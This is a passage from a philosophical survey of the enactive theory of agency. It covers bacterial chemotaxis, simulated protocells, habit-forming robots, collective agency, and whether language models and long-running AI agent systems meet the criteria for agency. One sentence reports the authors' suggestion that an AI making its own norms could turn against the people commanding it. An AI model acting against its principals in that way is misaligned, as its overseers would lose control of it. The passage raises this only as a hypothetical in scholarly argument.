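The best foods were the strongest attractants, but this alone does not show that the metabolism guides the swimming, because natural selection might have given the species its most sensitive receptors for its best foods. *Pseudomonas putida*, another soil bacterium, has a receptor like this, and its signal does not depend on digestion. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports that only one of 15 closely related compounds supported the cells' growth, and that the receptor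 bound that compound about nine times as tightly as the others on average.

The experiments in which Alexandre and colleagues interfered with the metabolism of *A. brasilense* are therefore more informative. Sodium fluoride stops the cells growing on fructose but not on malate. After 45 minutes in the fluoride, the cells no longer responded to fructose but still responded to malate. Cells that had built up an internal store of fuel ignored every attractant, although they could still swim and still avoided harmful chemicals.

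Further experiments traced the signal to the electron transport system, a chain of molecules that passes electrons from food to oxygen and captures energy on the way. Cells poisoned with myxothiazol, which blocks the chain, kept reversing direction, as they do when they meet a repellent. Adding chemicals that supply electrons beyond the blockage made these cells swim smoothly for about 27 seconds. The same chemicals had no effect on healthy cells, whose electron transport was already running at full capacity. If the cells had been detecting the chemicals through a receptor, they should have responded in both cases.

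Recent findings are less uniform. *An Azospirillum brasilense chemoreceptor that mediates nitrate chemotaxis has conditional roles* (Ganusova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) identifies a dedicated receptor that helps *A. brasilense* follow nitrate. *Chemotactic Interactions of Scenedesmus sp. and Azospirillum brasilense Investigated by Microfluidic Methods* reports only slight growth on oxaloacetate, which Alexandre and colleagues had listed as a strong attractant. This weakens the link between growth and attraction, though cells may get energy from a chemical without growing much on it.

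Even in *E. coli*, swimming depends more on metabolism than Adler had thought. Igor Zhulin and others reported in *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium* (1997) that it does swim towards glycerol, at concentrations as low as one micromolar. The cells had to metabolize the glycerol to respond, and they did not respond when lactate was already supplying their energy.

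*E. coli* has at least two receptors that respond to its energy supply, Aer and Tsr. Aer carries a molecule that gains or loses electrons as the cell's energy metabolism changes. Tsr detects serine directly, but it also seems to sense the differences in charge and acidity across the membrane that drive the flagella. Alexandre describes mutants with just one of these receptors that could still follow maltose, ribose and galactose, but they needed concentrations at least 100 times higher than normal cells do. So *E. coli* can find sugar by its effect on the cell's energy supply, but its specialized receptors detect much lower concentrations.

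### A simulated cell without receptors

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish three relationships between metabolism and chemotaxis.

- *Metabolism-independent*: the metabolism builds the swimming machinery, but short-term changes in the metabolism do not affect how it works. Adler's picture of *E. coli* is the standard example.
- *Metabolism-dependent*: receptors and a signalling pathway control the flagella, and the metabolism influences this pathway while it operates. Energy taxis in *A. brasilense* is an example.
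- *Metabolism-based*: the metabolism controls the flagella directly, without dedicated receptors or a separate pathway.

Metabolism-based chemotaxis is chemically plausible because fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, acts directly on the motors of *E. coli* and makes clockwise rotation more likely. But as of 2010, nobody had tested whether bacteria find food this way.

The model reduces metabolism to one overall reaction:

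energy resource + material resource → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up its own production and also decays. At each step of the simulation, the cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to its catalyst content. If the chance is one in a hundred, the cell takes an average of 99 steps in a straight line between tumbles. If the chance is one in two, it averages only one step, and since it stays put while tumbling, it barely moves. The cell therefore wanders when it is hungry and stays roughly where it is when well fed. This strategy, known as selective stopping, needs no record of past concentrations.

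Egbert and colleagues placed 100 of these cells at regular intervals in a square arena 200 units across and ran six experiments.

| Environment | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One source of both resources | Gathered around the source |
| The same source, with an alternative food spread evenly everywhere | Mostly failed to gather, because the alternative food kept them tumbling where they were |
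| Two foods in different corners, with an inhibitor of one food's digestion added halfway through | Gathered in both corners, then left the food they could no longer digest |
| Food everywhere, with a poison added halfway through that was strongest at one point | Moved away from the poison |
| A resource on the right that cells could use only after picking up another chemical on the left | Gathered on the right only after visiting the left |
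| Two resources that increased in perpendicular directions, with a patch of poison | Gathered where the combined conditions suited their metabolism, and not where either resource was most plentiful |

For the last experiment, Egbert and colleagues combined 50 runs, or 5,000 cells. The second and third experiments reproduce what Alexandre and colleagues saw when *A. brasilense* had stored fuel or could not digest fructose. However, Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates partly to produce such effects, and did not test how well the results hold up at other rates. The simulated cells also use no energy to swim and never use up the food around them. The model shows that a very simple mechanism could produce these patterns, but not that real bacteria use it.

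The model also shows why it is useful for behaviour to depend on metabolism. Whether a chemical attracts the simulated cell depends on what the chemical does to the cell's metabolism at the time. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A metabolism-based cell would avoid each compound by itself and stay where it found both, even if none of its ancestors had ever met them. A cell that relied on separate receptors would need new machinery to do the same.

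This is closer to Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity than the swimming in Barandiaran and Egbert's later viability model, where the cell responded only to food outside it. But the simulated cell isn't a complete agent either, because the program supplies its membrane and flagella and its metabolism does not build them.

### Behaviour that helps new chemistry to spread

In *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo use a similar model to study evolution. In the earlier example, a protocell gains an enzyme for digesting lactose. If its metabolism controls its swimming, it will immediately begin staying near lactose, without needing a lactose receptor. It then benefits more from the enzyme, which makes the enzyme more likely to persist in its descendants.

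Behaviour also influences metabolism. A cell that moves around meets more chemicals, and some may activate new reactions. In an early version of the work, a single new reactant changed the cell's behaviour from selective stopping to climbing gradients. Egbert and colleagues argue that such interactions could also have let early cells adjust to new conditions within their lifetimes and helped populations split into different species. The simulations illustrate these possibilities, but nobody has reconstructed such events from the history of life.

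### Whether it is better to sense the food or the metabolism

It may seem odd that bacteria have specialized receptors if metabolism-based swimming is so flexible. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the strategies using the equation from the viability model, where A is the concentration of the metabolism's own molecules and F is the concentration of food. He added the danger that the cell bursts from overfeeding if A reaches 8. The cell can raise or lower F by at most 2 per unit of time, in one of four ways.

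- *Sensing food*: dF/dt = 9.4(1.12 − F), which brings F to 1.12 whatever the state of the metabolism.
- *Sensing the metabolism's level*: dF/dt = 10(4 − A), which raises F when A is below 4 and lowers it when A is above 4.
- *Sensing the metabolism's rate of change*: dF/dt = −10·dA/dt, which raises F when A is falling and lowers it when A is growing.
- *Switching*: the cell relies mainly on its metabolism's rate of change when A is below about 2.65, and mainly on food when A is higher.

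Egbert searched for the settings that gave each strategy the best survival. To compare the strategies, suppose A and F both start at 2. If F stayed at 2, this small cell would grow until it burst, so it has to act. Solving Egbert's equations numerically gives the following results.

| Strategy | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|
| Sensing food | It cuts F to 1.12 while A is still below 2.4. At that food level a cell needs A to be above about 2.96, so it starves. |
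| Sensing the metabolism's level | It keeps raising F until A is close to 4. By then F is about 2.8, too high to bring down in time, and the cell bursts. |
| Sensing the metabolism's rate of change | It stops growing with A at about 2.3 and F at about 1.2. It survives, but with little in reserve. |
| Switching | It grows slowly past the danger of starvation and settles with A at about 4.1. |

The cell that senses only food starves because 1.12 is not the right amount for every metabolic state, while the cell that senses only its metabolic level bursts because it cannot detect how much food it has already gathered.

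Egbert tested each strategy from 65,536 starting conditions. Sensing food kept the cell alive in more of them than sensing the metabolism's level, although he notes that other reaction rates might reverse this result. Sensing the rate of change did better than either, since growth depends on both A and F, and switching did best. A cell can therefore sustain its metabolism better by not relying on metabolic signals alone.

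Egbert also simulated bacteria along a gradient of food and found that the strategies produced different patterns of movement. Cells that sensed only food moved the same way whether they began starved or overfed, while the movement of the others depended on their starting state. He suggests that experimenters could use such differences to learn how real bacteria combine the two kinds of sensing.

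### What to say about a cell that follows its receptors

Defenders of the 2009 definition could deny that a bacterium is an agent if its swimming is entirely independent of its metabolism, which would fit their requirement that the whole system regulate the interaction. When a mutant that cannot digest galactose swims towards it, the sugar receptor does what it would do in a healthy cell, and nothing in the standard pathway could correct the mistake.

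The drawback is that the same *E. coli* cell might be an agent when it follows glycerol but not when it follows a trace of galactose, although it uses the same flagella for both. The definition allows this because it makes agency relative to a particular coupling. But Alexandre points out that different kinds of receptors work in clusters and combine their signals into a single output to the motors. The cell's energy supply could therefore affect its tumbling even while it follows a sugar, so bacteria that swim entirely independently of their metabolism may be rare.

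Alternatively, a slower influence of metabolism on the swimming machinery might be enough. *High-throughput transcriptome sequencing and comparative analysis of Escherichia coli and Schizosaccharomyces pombe* reports that *E. coli* cells grew large flagella on glycerol and acetate but had none on glucose. The food supply thus affects whether the cells can swim in search of other food. Signalling also affects metabolism. *The Azospirillum brasilense Core Chemotaxis Proteins CheA1 and CheA4 Link Chemotaxis Signaling* (Ganusova, Vo and colleagues, 2021) reports major changes in the metabolism of *A. brasilense* when it lacked one or both of two signalling proteins. This is a reason to count signalling among the processes that make up the cell, rather than as a device attached to it.

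This proposal needs a limit, because a cell's metabolism builds all of its parts, including a pump that runs at a constant rate whatever the cell needs. If being built by the metabolism were enough, any useful part would make the cell an agent. A better version would require the construction to vary with the cell's condition, as the growth of flagella seems to. But then the cell regulates its ability to search over a period of growth, and it still isn't clear that it regulates each turn while swimming.

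Barandiaran and Moreno defended a more positive view of the separation in *Adaptivity: From Metabolism to Behavior* (2008). They argued that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem whose dynamics are partly decoupled from the metabolism, within a system that remains integrated. On this view, specialized receptors are an advance in agency because they let a cell respond to food before a shortage affects its metabolism, and at concentrations too low to noticeably change its energy supply.

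This seems the most convincing of the three options, and Egbert's comparison supports it, because his most successful cell combined both kinds of sensing. It also explains why a more capable agent can make new kinds of mistake, since a receptor can respond to a sugar that the cell cannot use. But the separation has to be partial, because the original objection would apply again if the receptors kept controlling the flagella in the same way while the cell starved.

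To test whether a bacterium's metabolism influences its swimming, an experimenter could leave the galactose mutants in a gradient of galactose, with no other food, until their energy began to run low. If they then started to leave the sugar, their metabolic condition would be influencing their swimming. If they stayed until they could no longer swim, this particular behaviour would look much more like something a part of the cell does than something the whole cell does.

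## Whether habits can make an agent without metabolism

Writers in the autonomy tradition disagree about whether an agent has to be alive. The tradition's simplest agent is a living thing, a bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming. Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno tie agency to living organization, which makes it a biological phenomenon. Barandiaran and colleagues also take living things as the model case, but they consider life sufficient for agency rather than necessary, because their definition leaves open what an agent's processes are made of.

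The dispute also affects how we explain behaviour that does not serve survival, such as a hunger strike. In *Sensorimotor agency*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran trace interests beyond survival to a network of habits. They think such a network can maintain itself, as a metabolism does, and meet the conditions for agency.

### From a single habit to a way of life

William James called animals "bundles of habit". Behaviourist psychologists later reduced a habit to a statistical link between a stimulus and a response. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) return to an older, richer idea of habit. They compare a habit to a footpath across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, the bare ground attracts more walkers, and the path lasts as long as people use it.

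Barandiaran developed this idea into a three-step theory of sensorimotor autonomy in his 2008 doctoral thesis and later work.

1. *Exercise strengthens a habit.* Practising a movement changes the nerves and muscles that produce it, which makes the person more likely to repeat it. According to *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, people may prefer one of several equally effective methods simply because it is habitual and comfortable. Without exercise a habit fades, so it is precarious in the same way as a protocell's reactions.
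2. *Habits support one another.* Someone who cycles to work also learns to mend punctures. If she gave up cycling, she would soon be out of practice at repairs, and if she could not do repairs, she would soon stop cycling.
3. *The network can survive or break down.* When enough habits depend on one another, they form a way of life that the person's behaviour can sustain or undermine.

The three conditions for agency then apply to the network much as they apply to a cell.

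| Condition | In a protocell | In a network of cycling habits |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The reactions and the membrane need one another and run down separately | The habits need one another and fade separately |
| Interactional asymmetry | The cell opens its pores and changes how fast food enters | The cyclist takes a quieter road and changes what traffic she meets |
| Normativity | The change can save the cell or fail to | The change can make it easier or harder to keep cycling |

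*Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the role of a habit in behaviour to that of the self-producing cell in biology. But a cell contains many processes that need one another, whereas a single habit may need only its own repetition. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Coenhabiting Interpersonal Inter-Identities in Recurrent Social Interaction*, Barandiaran wrote that one habit gives just "a first approximation" to a sensorimotor identity with norms. Barandiaran and Rama write in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They think anything with an identity to preserve needs a complex web of habits.

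### A robot that wears its own paths

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulated robot to find out whether habits could sustain themselves in this way. They call its controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. The medium determines how the motor speeds will change for every combination of sensor readings and motor speeds. It is deformable because the robot's behaviour alters it, and iterant because these alterations make the robot more likely to repeat what it has done.

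The medium consists of nodes. Each node records a state that the robot's sensors and motors have been in, how that state was changing at the time, and a weight w, which starts at zero. The weight then changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10c

where c measures how close the robot's present state is to the recorded one. If every reading runs from 0 to 1, c is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and almost zero at 0.1. A node therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time while the robot is doing something quite different, and gains nine while the robot is in exactly the recorded state. It keeps its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time there and the rest far away.

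Nodes close to the robot's present state have the most influence on the motors. Each node makes the motor speeds change as they did when the robot recorded it, and also draws them towards the recorded speeds, which helps the robot return to familiar states. The robot follows an average of these influences, in which each node counts in proportion to c and to its strength,

s = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0025w))

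A new node has a strength of 1. Its strength rises towards 2 with use and falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 units of time without use. The robot records new nodes as it passes through regions where nodes have become sparse or weak. A habit can therefore outlast the nodes that first produced it, much as a cell outlasts its molecules.

In the simplest experiment, the robot had one motor and one light sensor and moved along a line. Egbert and Barandiaran drove it back and forth on one side of a lamp for 20 units of time, then let the medium control it. The robot kept moving back and forth at about the same pace and distance from the lamp. When they later moved it back to its starting point, it quickly resumed the same movement.

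A second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. Egbert and Barandiaran trained it in separate runs to drive straight towards a lamp, to weave towards it, or to avoid it. During and after training, they moved it to a random place every 50 units of time. The robot kept up each behaviour for longer than the nodes from its training would have remained effective without reinforcement.

Egbert and Barandiaran then skipped the training and gave the robot 5,000 random nodes. Starting from random positions, it settled into patterns that they sorted by eye into five groups, including a square with rounded corners around the lamp. Some other robots with random nodes formed habits that kept them away from the light. One robot's habit of circling tightly did not last, because each circle brought it slightly closer to the lamp until it reached a state in which different nodes took control.

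These habits depend on the robot's wheels and sensors and on the lamp, as well as on the nodes. If something prevents the robot from carrying out a habit, the nodes fade and the habit disappears. Habits can also affect one another. A robot that always avoids the lamp never encounters bright light, so it cannot form habits that require it. Egbert and Barandiaran left open whether one habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a self-regulating network of habits.

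### Whether a fading habit can save itself

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) simulated a robot with the same kind of medium and applied the 2009 definition to structures in the simulation. He argued that some of these structures are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their own viability. He compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one that works the same way whatever the state of the metabolism and one that the metabolism controls directly.

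A habit might recover from a disturbance without responding to its own condition, and the equations of the 2014 medium suggest that this often happens. The robot follows an average across the nodes, so halving the strength of every node leaves its movements unchanged. A habit that is fading evenly therefore produces the same behaviour as before, whereas a starving cell in the metabolism-based model wanders off and may find food.

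A node's strength matters only when nearby nodes differ in strength, and then the weaker ones have less influence. Neglecting a habit therefore tends to lead to further neglect, whereas hunger usually makes an animal look for food. The pull towards familiar states protects a habit from disturbances but doesn't increase when the habit is in danger.

None of this rules out adaptation by larger structures. If part of a habit weakens, the robot's path changes, and the new path might happen to strengthen that part again. An experimenter could test this by weakening some of a habit's nodes and checking whether the robot returns to them more often.

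### Goals within a network of habits

A self-sustaining habit helps explain why someone keeps doing something, but not what they are trying to achieve, so Barandiaran and Rama add an account of goals. They treat a goal as a constraint on which patterns of behaviour come next, rather than as one of those patterns. For example, someone whose goal is to have a drink might walk to the fridge or to a shop.

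Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the idea with a ball on a hilly surface. The shape of the surface determines where the ball settles, which mathematicians call an attractor. But if a goal were just an attractor, a system's goal would be wherever it ended up, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also usually stop attracting us once we achieve them. They therefore compare goals to temporary valleys in an elastic blanket, which changes shape as the ball moves. They add that the agent is not the ball, since agency includes shaping the blanket.

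Goals also serve other goals. In one of their examples, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular glass. When there is none in the fridge or the pantry, the guest tries a shop and then a café. If the guest couldn't find ginger ale anywhere, they could still pursue the broader goal of feeling at ease by having something else. The most general goal is to maintain the guest's whole network of habits.

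Behaviour is goal-directed, on this account, only if it meets three requirements.

- *Initiation*: the goal begins to shape what the agent does. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- *Modulation*: the agent can compensate for disturbances or try another method when something is in the way.
- *Termination*: success leads on to something else, while failure leads to another attempt, a different method, or giving up in a way that affects what the agent does next.

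Someone who compulsively checks a locked door fails the last requirement, because finding it locked makes no difference to what they do.

Barandiaran and Rama apply this account to a well-known experiment with infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant searches at A again. The search still seems goal-directed, because infants change direction if someone moves the box they are crawling towards, and they look at other people more after finding the box empty.

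Barandiaran and Rama see the A-not-B error as a failure to coordinate what the infant has just seen with the habit of going to A. The habit tends to repeat itself, which conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. This fits the finding that infants do better at B if they stand up to search instead of sitting, since a change of posture could disrupt the habit without giving them new information about where the toy is.

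The account explains how the infant can be wrong, and it does so without appealing to evolution or an observer's wishes. But it relies on the infant's goal of getting the toy, and the experiments do not show that this goal helps maintain the infant's whole network of habits. Missing a toy probably does not harm that network. Barandiaran and Rama even note that such errors may help infants develop flexible behaviour.

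### A habit that harms its owner

If habits have norms of their own, those norms should sometimes conflict with what the body needs. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that habits can harm their "host". In a standard laboratory example they mention, a rat short of salt takes its familiar route to water even though another route leads to much saltier water.

Smoking is a harder case. A cigarette harms the smoker's body, but smoking it strengthens the habit. It may also support or disrupt the smoker's other habits. Smoking during breaks might help sustain friendships with colleagues, while a severe addiction might displace work and family life. The same cigarette can therefore be good or bad depending on which self-maintaining system we consider.

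If a single habit could be an agent, a smoking habit might be one, with the smoker as its environment, and each of us would contain many agents. Requiring a network of habits avoids this result. The smoker can still act in pursuit of a cigarette. For example, a smoker who finds one shop closed, drives to another and goes home once they have cigarettes meets all of Barandiaran and Rama's requirements.

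The smoker may still wish to be different. James and Froese (2025), in *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, give "I don't want to want to smoke" as an example of a second-order intention, an intention about one's own intentions. Barandiaran and Rama similarly reserve "intentional agency" for agents that can reshape their own goals. A smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit has goals but only limited control over them. This description seems more accurate than saying that addicts do not act or that they simply do what they want.

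However, nicotine acts directly on the brain, so repetition is not the only thing that sustains the habit. A more serious difficulty is that a life organized entirely around a drug might be a stable network of habits. Buying the drug, using it and spending time with other users could support one another, and treatment would then threaten the network. We can still call the drug bad for the person's body, but that judgement relies on biological norms, and the network's own norms might favour the addiction. Unless the drug use conflicts with some of the person's other habits or goals, the theory of habits cannot explain what has gone wrong without reference to the body.

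### Flocks, colonies and people with machines

Groups might also maintain themselves without a metabolism of their own. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, note that the 2009 definition allows this and ask which groups of agents could themselves be agents.

Simulated birds form a flock if each follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of its neighbours, and stay close to them. Stapleton and Froese think that a flock may be an individual and probably satisfies interactional asymmetry. They doubt that it has norms, because a flock exists exactly when the birds follow the rules, so it has no way to do better or worse.

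This argument overlooks that a flock can also thin out gradually. A better reason to deny that flocks are agents is that the birds follow the same rules whether the flock is thriving or about to scatter. The rule about staying close brings strays back, but this is more like a pendulum returning to rest than a response to danger.

Colonies of ants, bees and termites are more convincing candidates for agency. Their members have specialized jobs and cannot survive alone, chemical markers distinguish them from outsiders, and guards defend the entrances. The colony's food supply and temperature influence what its members do, and their work keeps both within safe limits. Stapleton and Froese conclude that a colony may be an agent made up of agents. On this view, when a bee stings, both the bee and its colony could be acting, even though the sting serves only the colony.

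Stapleton and Froese describe agency as a matter of degree. An insect colony is less unified than an animal's body, because it moves to a new nest only when each insect goes there. Cells in a body may have the opposite problem, since the body constrains them so tightly that it can even make them destroy themselves. Human institutions may also be agents to some extent. A country, for instance, can outlast its founders and deal with other countries. But Stapleton and Froese are more sceptical that a group could have its own point of view. They think this requires a system for monitoring and regulating internal processes, which would be hard to sustain without a physically integrated body.

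Tomczyk counts a person and a computer program as a single agent in some tasks, and she counts certain groups as agents too. None of these systems is alive as a whole, but she thinks they can meet the three conditions because their human members are alive. These cases support the claim that agency can exist at more than one level, but they do not show that it can exist without living parts.

The theory of habits suggests that when people work with machines, the person is often the only agent. A driver's habit of following a navigation device depends on the device, just as the simulated robot's habits depend on the lamp. But the device, like a stored bicycle wheel, does not fade when nobody uses it, so it can support the activity without being one of the precarious processes that sustain one another. The agent seems to be the driver, whose habits include using and charging the device, and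 there is no need to add a second agent made up of both. Two colleagues are different, because each one's routines may fade without the other's.

### Habits that need a living body

Animals and people have habits only while metabolism keeps them alive. Someone who ties agency to life could therefore say that the organism is the only agent, and that its habits are just some of the ways it acts.

Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy can reply that one level may depend on another without sharing its norms. Metabolism, for example, depends on chemical bonds, which have no needs. Barandiaran and Rama similarly hold that the organization of behaviour has its own norms, although it and the body support each other. The examples of the rat and the smoker strengthen this reply, because what sustains their habits differs from what their bodies need.

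The reply shows that depending on metabolism does not prevent habits from having norms, but not that habits form a separate individual. An animal's habits depend on its metabolism, and its metabolism depends on habits such as finding food. By the tradition's own criterion, the two therefore seem to belong to one network, whose parts can have conflicting requirements.

A defender could point out that habits and metabolism can be separated, since a patient in a long coma may stay alive with help from nurses while old skills fade. But this example shows metabolism continuing without the exercise of habits, and the dispute is about whether habits can make an agent without metabolism.

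The simulated robot is the clearest case of habits without metabolism, but Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their model includes no thermodynamics. Its nodes fade because the programmers put a −1 in the equation for their weight. Its simulated wheels and sensors do not wear out, and they would remain even if every habit disappeared. The model shows that patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves, but not that they can sustain the material they depend on.

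Brains come closer to doing this. Barandiaran and Rama point out that activity strengthens or weakens the connections between nerve cells and helps shape the brain as it develops. Exercising a habit therefore helps maintain some of the structures the habit needs. They compare this to the closure of constraints in organisms. But nerve cells also need oxygen and nutrients, so a full account of how the brain maintains itself has to include metabolism.

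Habits seem able to give an animal norms that its metabolism does not. For a network of habits to be an agent without metabolism, its activity would have to maintain the structures it depends on in some other way.

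## Robots and language models judged by the criteria

*Defining Agency* opens with several cases, including a Khepera robot driving around an arena. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that driving around is not enough to make the robot an agent. In their view, people usually call a robot an agent either because its mechanical structure holds its parts together, so that it moves as one thing, or because it performs well by a standard that its designer finds useful. Neither reason depends on the robot's own activity, since the bolts hold it together even when it is parked and someone else chose the standard.

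Suppose an engineer programs the robot to maximize the time it spends in the lit half of the arena, and the robot learns to do this very well. If the engineer then replaced "lit" with "dark" in the program, every past success would count as a failure, but the robot's body would be no better or worse off. Nobody can change what counts as success for a bacterium this way, because its need for sugar depends on its metabolism and not on how anyone describes its task.

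Barandiaran and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers stop treating systems that only optimize an externally fixed function as models of agency. In a better model, what the system does would affect whether it can carry on. They still saw a use for robotics, since a robot that meets one of their conditions can help researchers study that condition.

### Robots with limits to stay within

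Engineers can give a robot internal variables that it has to keep within bounds, as Maes suggested with her "viability zone". The most familiar example is battery charge. If b is the charge, then

db/dt = c − u

where c is the rate at which a charger supplies energy, which is zero away from the charger, and u is the rate at which the robot uses it. A robot that drives to its charger whenever b falls below a fifth of its maximum changes c in response to its own condition. In form, this is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

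Unlike a living cell, the robot can be restarted after it fails. If b reaches zero, the robot stops, but its wheels, circuits and program remain, and someone can plug it in a month later. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a metabolism, every term in the equation for dA/dt contains A, the concentration of the cell's own molecules. Once A reaches zero, adding food cannot restore it, because none of those molecules are left to use the food.

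Restarting is an imperfect test, since laboratories can freeze and revive living cells. But a freezer preserves a cell by slowing the decay that would otherwise destroy it, while a switched-off robot stays intact without such help. The robot's parts are not precarious in the tradition's sense. The robot keeps itself moving by keeping its battery charged, but it would still exist if the battery ran out.

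Froese and Ziemke proposed, as design principles, that an artificial agent should produce and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions and regulate its interactions to stay viable. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) report that engineers have struggled to build machines that physically produce themselves. Some researchers have therefore tried to make patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves instead, as in the simulated habit-forming robot. Kiverstein and colleagues do not claim that a self-producing machine is impossible, and they hope that the free energy principle, a general mathematical theory of how systems persist, will help engineers model autonomy.

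### The verdict on language models

A large language model is a program that continues a text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to such models, using GPT-3 as its main example. Barandiaran and Almendros have since revised the paper to cover systems from 2025.

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. It represents each token by a list of 12,288 numbers.
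3. It passes these numbers through 96 blocks of calculations, whose parameters stay fixed while it runs.
4. It assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The parameters come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers usually train such models further on people's ratings of the models' answers.

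Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models do not meet the individuality criterion. People build and maintain the model, and running it neither produces nor changes its parameters. It is also unclear what the individual would be. The lists of numbers the model computes exist only while it processes a text, the parameters are a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it calculates.

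Barandiaran and Almendros also judge that language models fail the normativity criterion. A model does not start to break down when it answers badly, and people chose the error measure that training reduces. They call its output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people can accept. They add that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check.

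They consider that a language model partly meets the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, and the model keeps no internal state of its own. But each token it adds changes the text from which it calculates the next one. With a stored memory, tools and instructions to plan, it can influence the conditions under which it continues.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton can carry out a complicated sequence of operations without supervision, but it does not define its own identity or norms. A language model is an interlocutor in two senses, since it takes part in conversations and also stands between its users and the human writing it learned from. Barandiaran and Almendros reserve "action" for agents and "operation" for machines, and use "task" for anything that both can do. Translating a letter is a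 task, which a human translator performs as an action and a language model as an operation.

Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion that language models lack agency implies no limit on what the models can do. They call the models' achievements unprecedented and accept that, with the right extensions, language models may already be autonomous agents in the engineers' sense, meaning automatic systems that perform well over a series of tasks. A language model can write software without meeting the three conditions, all of which a bacterium meets. They also suggest that the lack of agency may make the models safer, because a system that made its own norms could turn against the people giving it commands.

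A model that is not an agent can still affect the agency of the person using it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose software suggests the next words in her own style. She may accept a sentence as hers without having written it, which they call "midtended" agency. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts that language models lack autonomy, and so denies that talking to one is a joint activity of two autonomous agents. But it argues that such conversations may increase or reduce the user's autonomy.

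### Systems that run for a long time

Much of the software now sold as "AI agents" places a language model inside a larger program that stores notes, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), such systems can use this feedback to choose their next step, and some run long enough that a software update may arrive mid-task. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that they can revise their plans and check their progress until they judge a task complete. A request, an event or a schedule still usually starts them.

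These changes affect some of the premises in Barandiaran and Almendros's argument and leave others alone.

| Premise | Condition it bears on | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt drives the system throughout | Interactional asymmetry | No, though something outside usually starts it |
| The system keeps no internal state | Interactional asymmetry | Only for the model by itself, since the larger program stores a memory |
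| The system does not notice mistakes unless someone asks it to check | Normativity | No, since many systems check their own progress |
| Other people set its goals and standards | Normativity | Mostly yes |
| Its parts do not run down when it performs badly | Individuality and normativity | Yes |
| Its activity does not produce the parts it runs on | Individuality | Yes |

The premises that no longer hold described how people used language models at the time. Most of the others concern how the system comes to exist and what keeps it in existence, and longer runs and better tools do not change either.

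The verdict on asymmetry now looks too cautious. A program that installs a new tool or changes how often it wakes up alters how it interacts with its surroundings, and the change depends on the program's own state. James Watt's governor does much less and still meets the condition. An outside trigger cannot disqualify a program either, because bacteria also respond to changes around them. Barandiaran and Almendros hesitate partly because the model has no norms of its own to guide the interaction, but that objection concerns normativity. If we treat the two conditions separately, long-running systems seem to meet the asymmetry condition about as well as the governor does.

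In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. They think language models fail on both counts, because a model needs an external signal to tell whether its output is good. This seems too harsh on a program that writes code, runs a test and fixes the faults the test reveals. The model gets the test result from outside itself, but a bacterium also gets its evidence about sugar that way.

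Rafiee and Sutton make a stronger case about the standards. Somebody else wanted the code, and the program is no worse off if the test keeps failing. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, makes evaluation part of the program's activity, but a designer normally defines the reward. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a training method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, but here too people write the principles it applies.

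### Software that has to pay for its own running

Designers could try to give a program a stake in its own success by charging it for every step. Two projects from 2026 do this, and both compare the result with the 2009 conditions.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a small neural network whose history is recorded on Solana, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers check, so no single party can rewrite it unnoticed. A secret key determines all 416 of the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations. At every step, the blockchain checks a mathematical proof that the weights still match the key and rejects the step if someone has substituted a different network.

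Suzuki presents this as individuality in the limited sense that others can identify the network and follow it over time. He says that the network does not produce itself. Its identity also depends on the computers that do the checking, so it is more like an unforgeable passport than a cell membrane. The agent holds its own key only in a qualified sense, because the key is stored on the operator's computer. Anyone who copied it could act as the agent, and the operator can stop the agent at any time.

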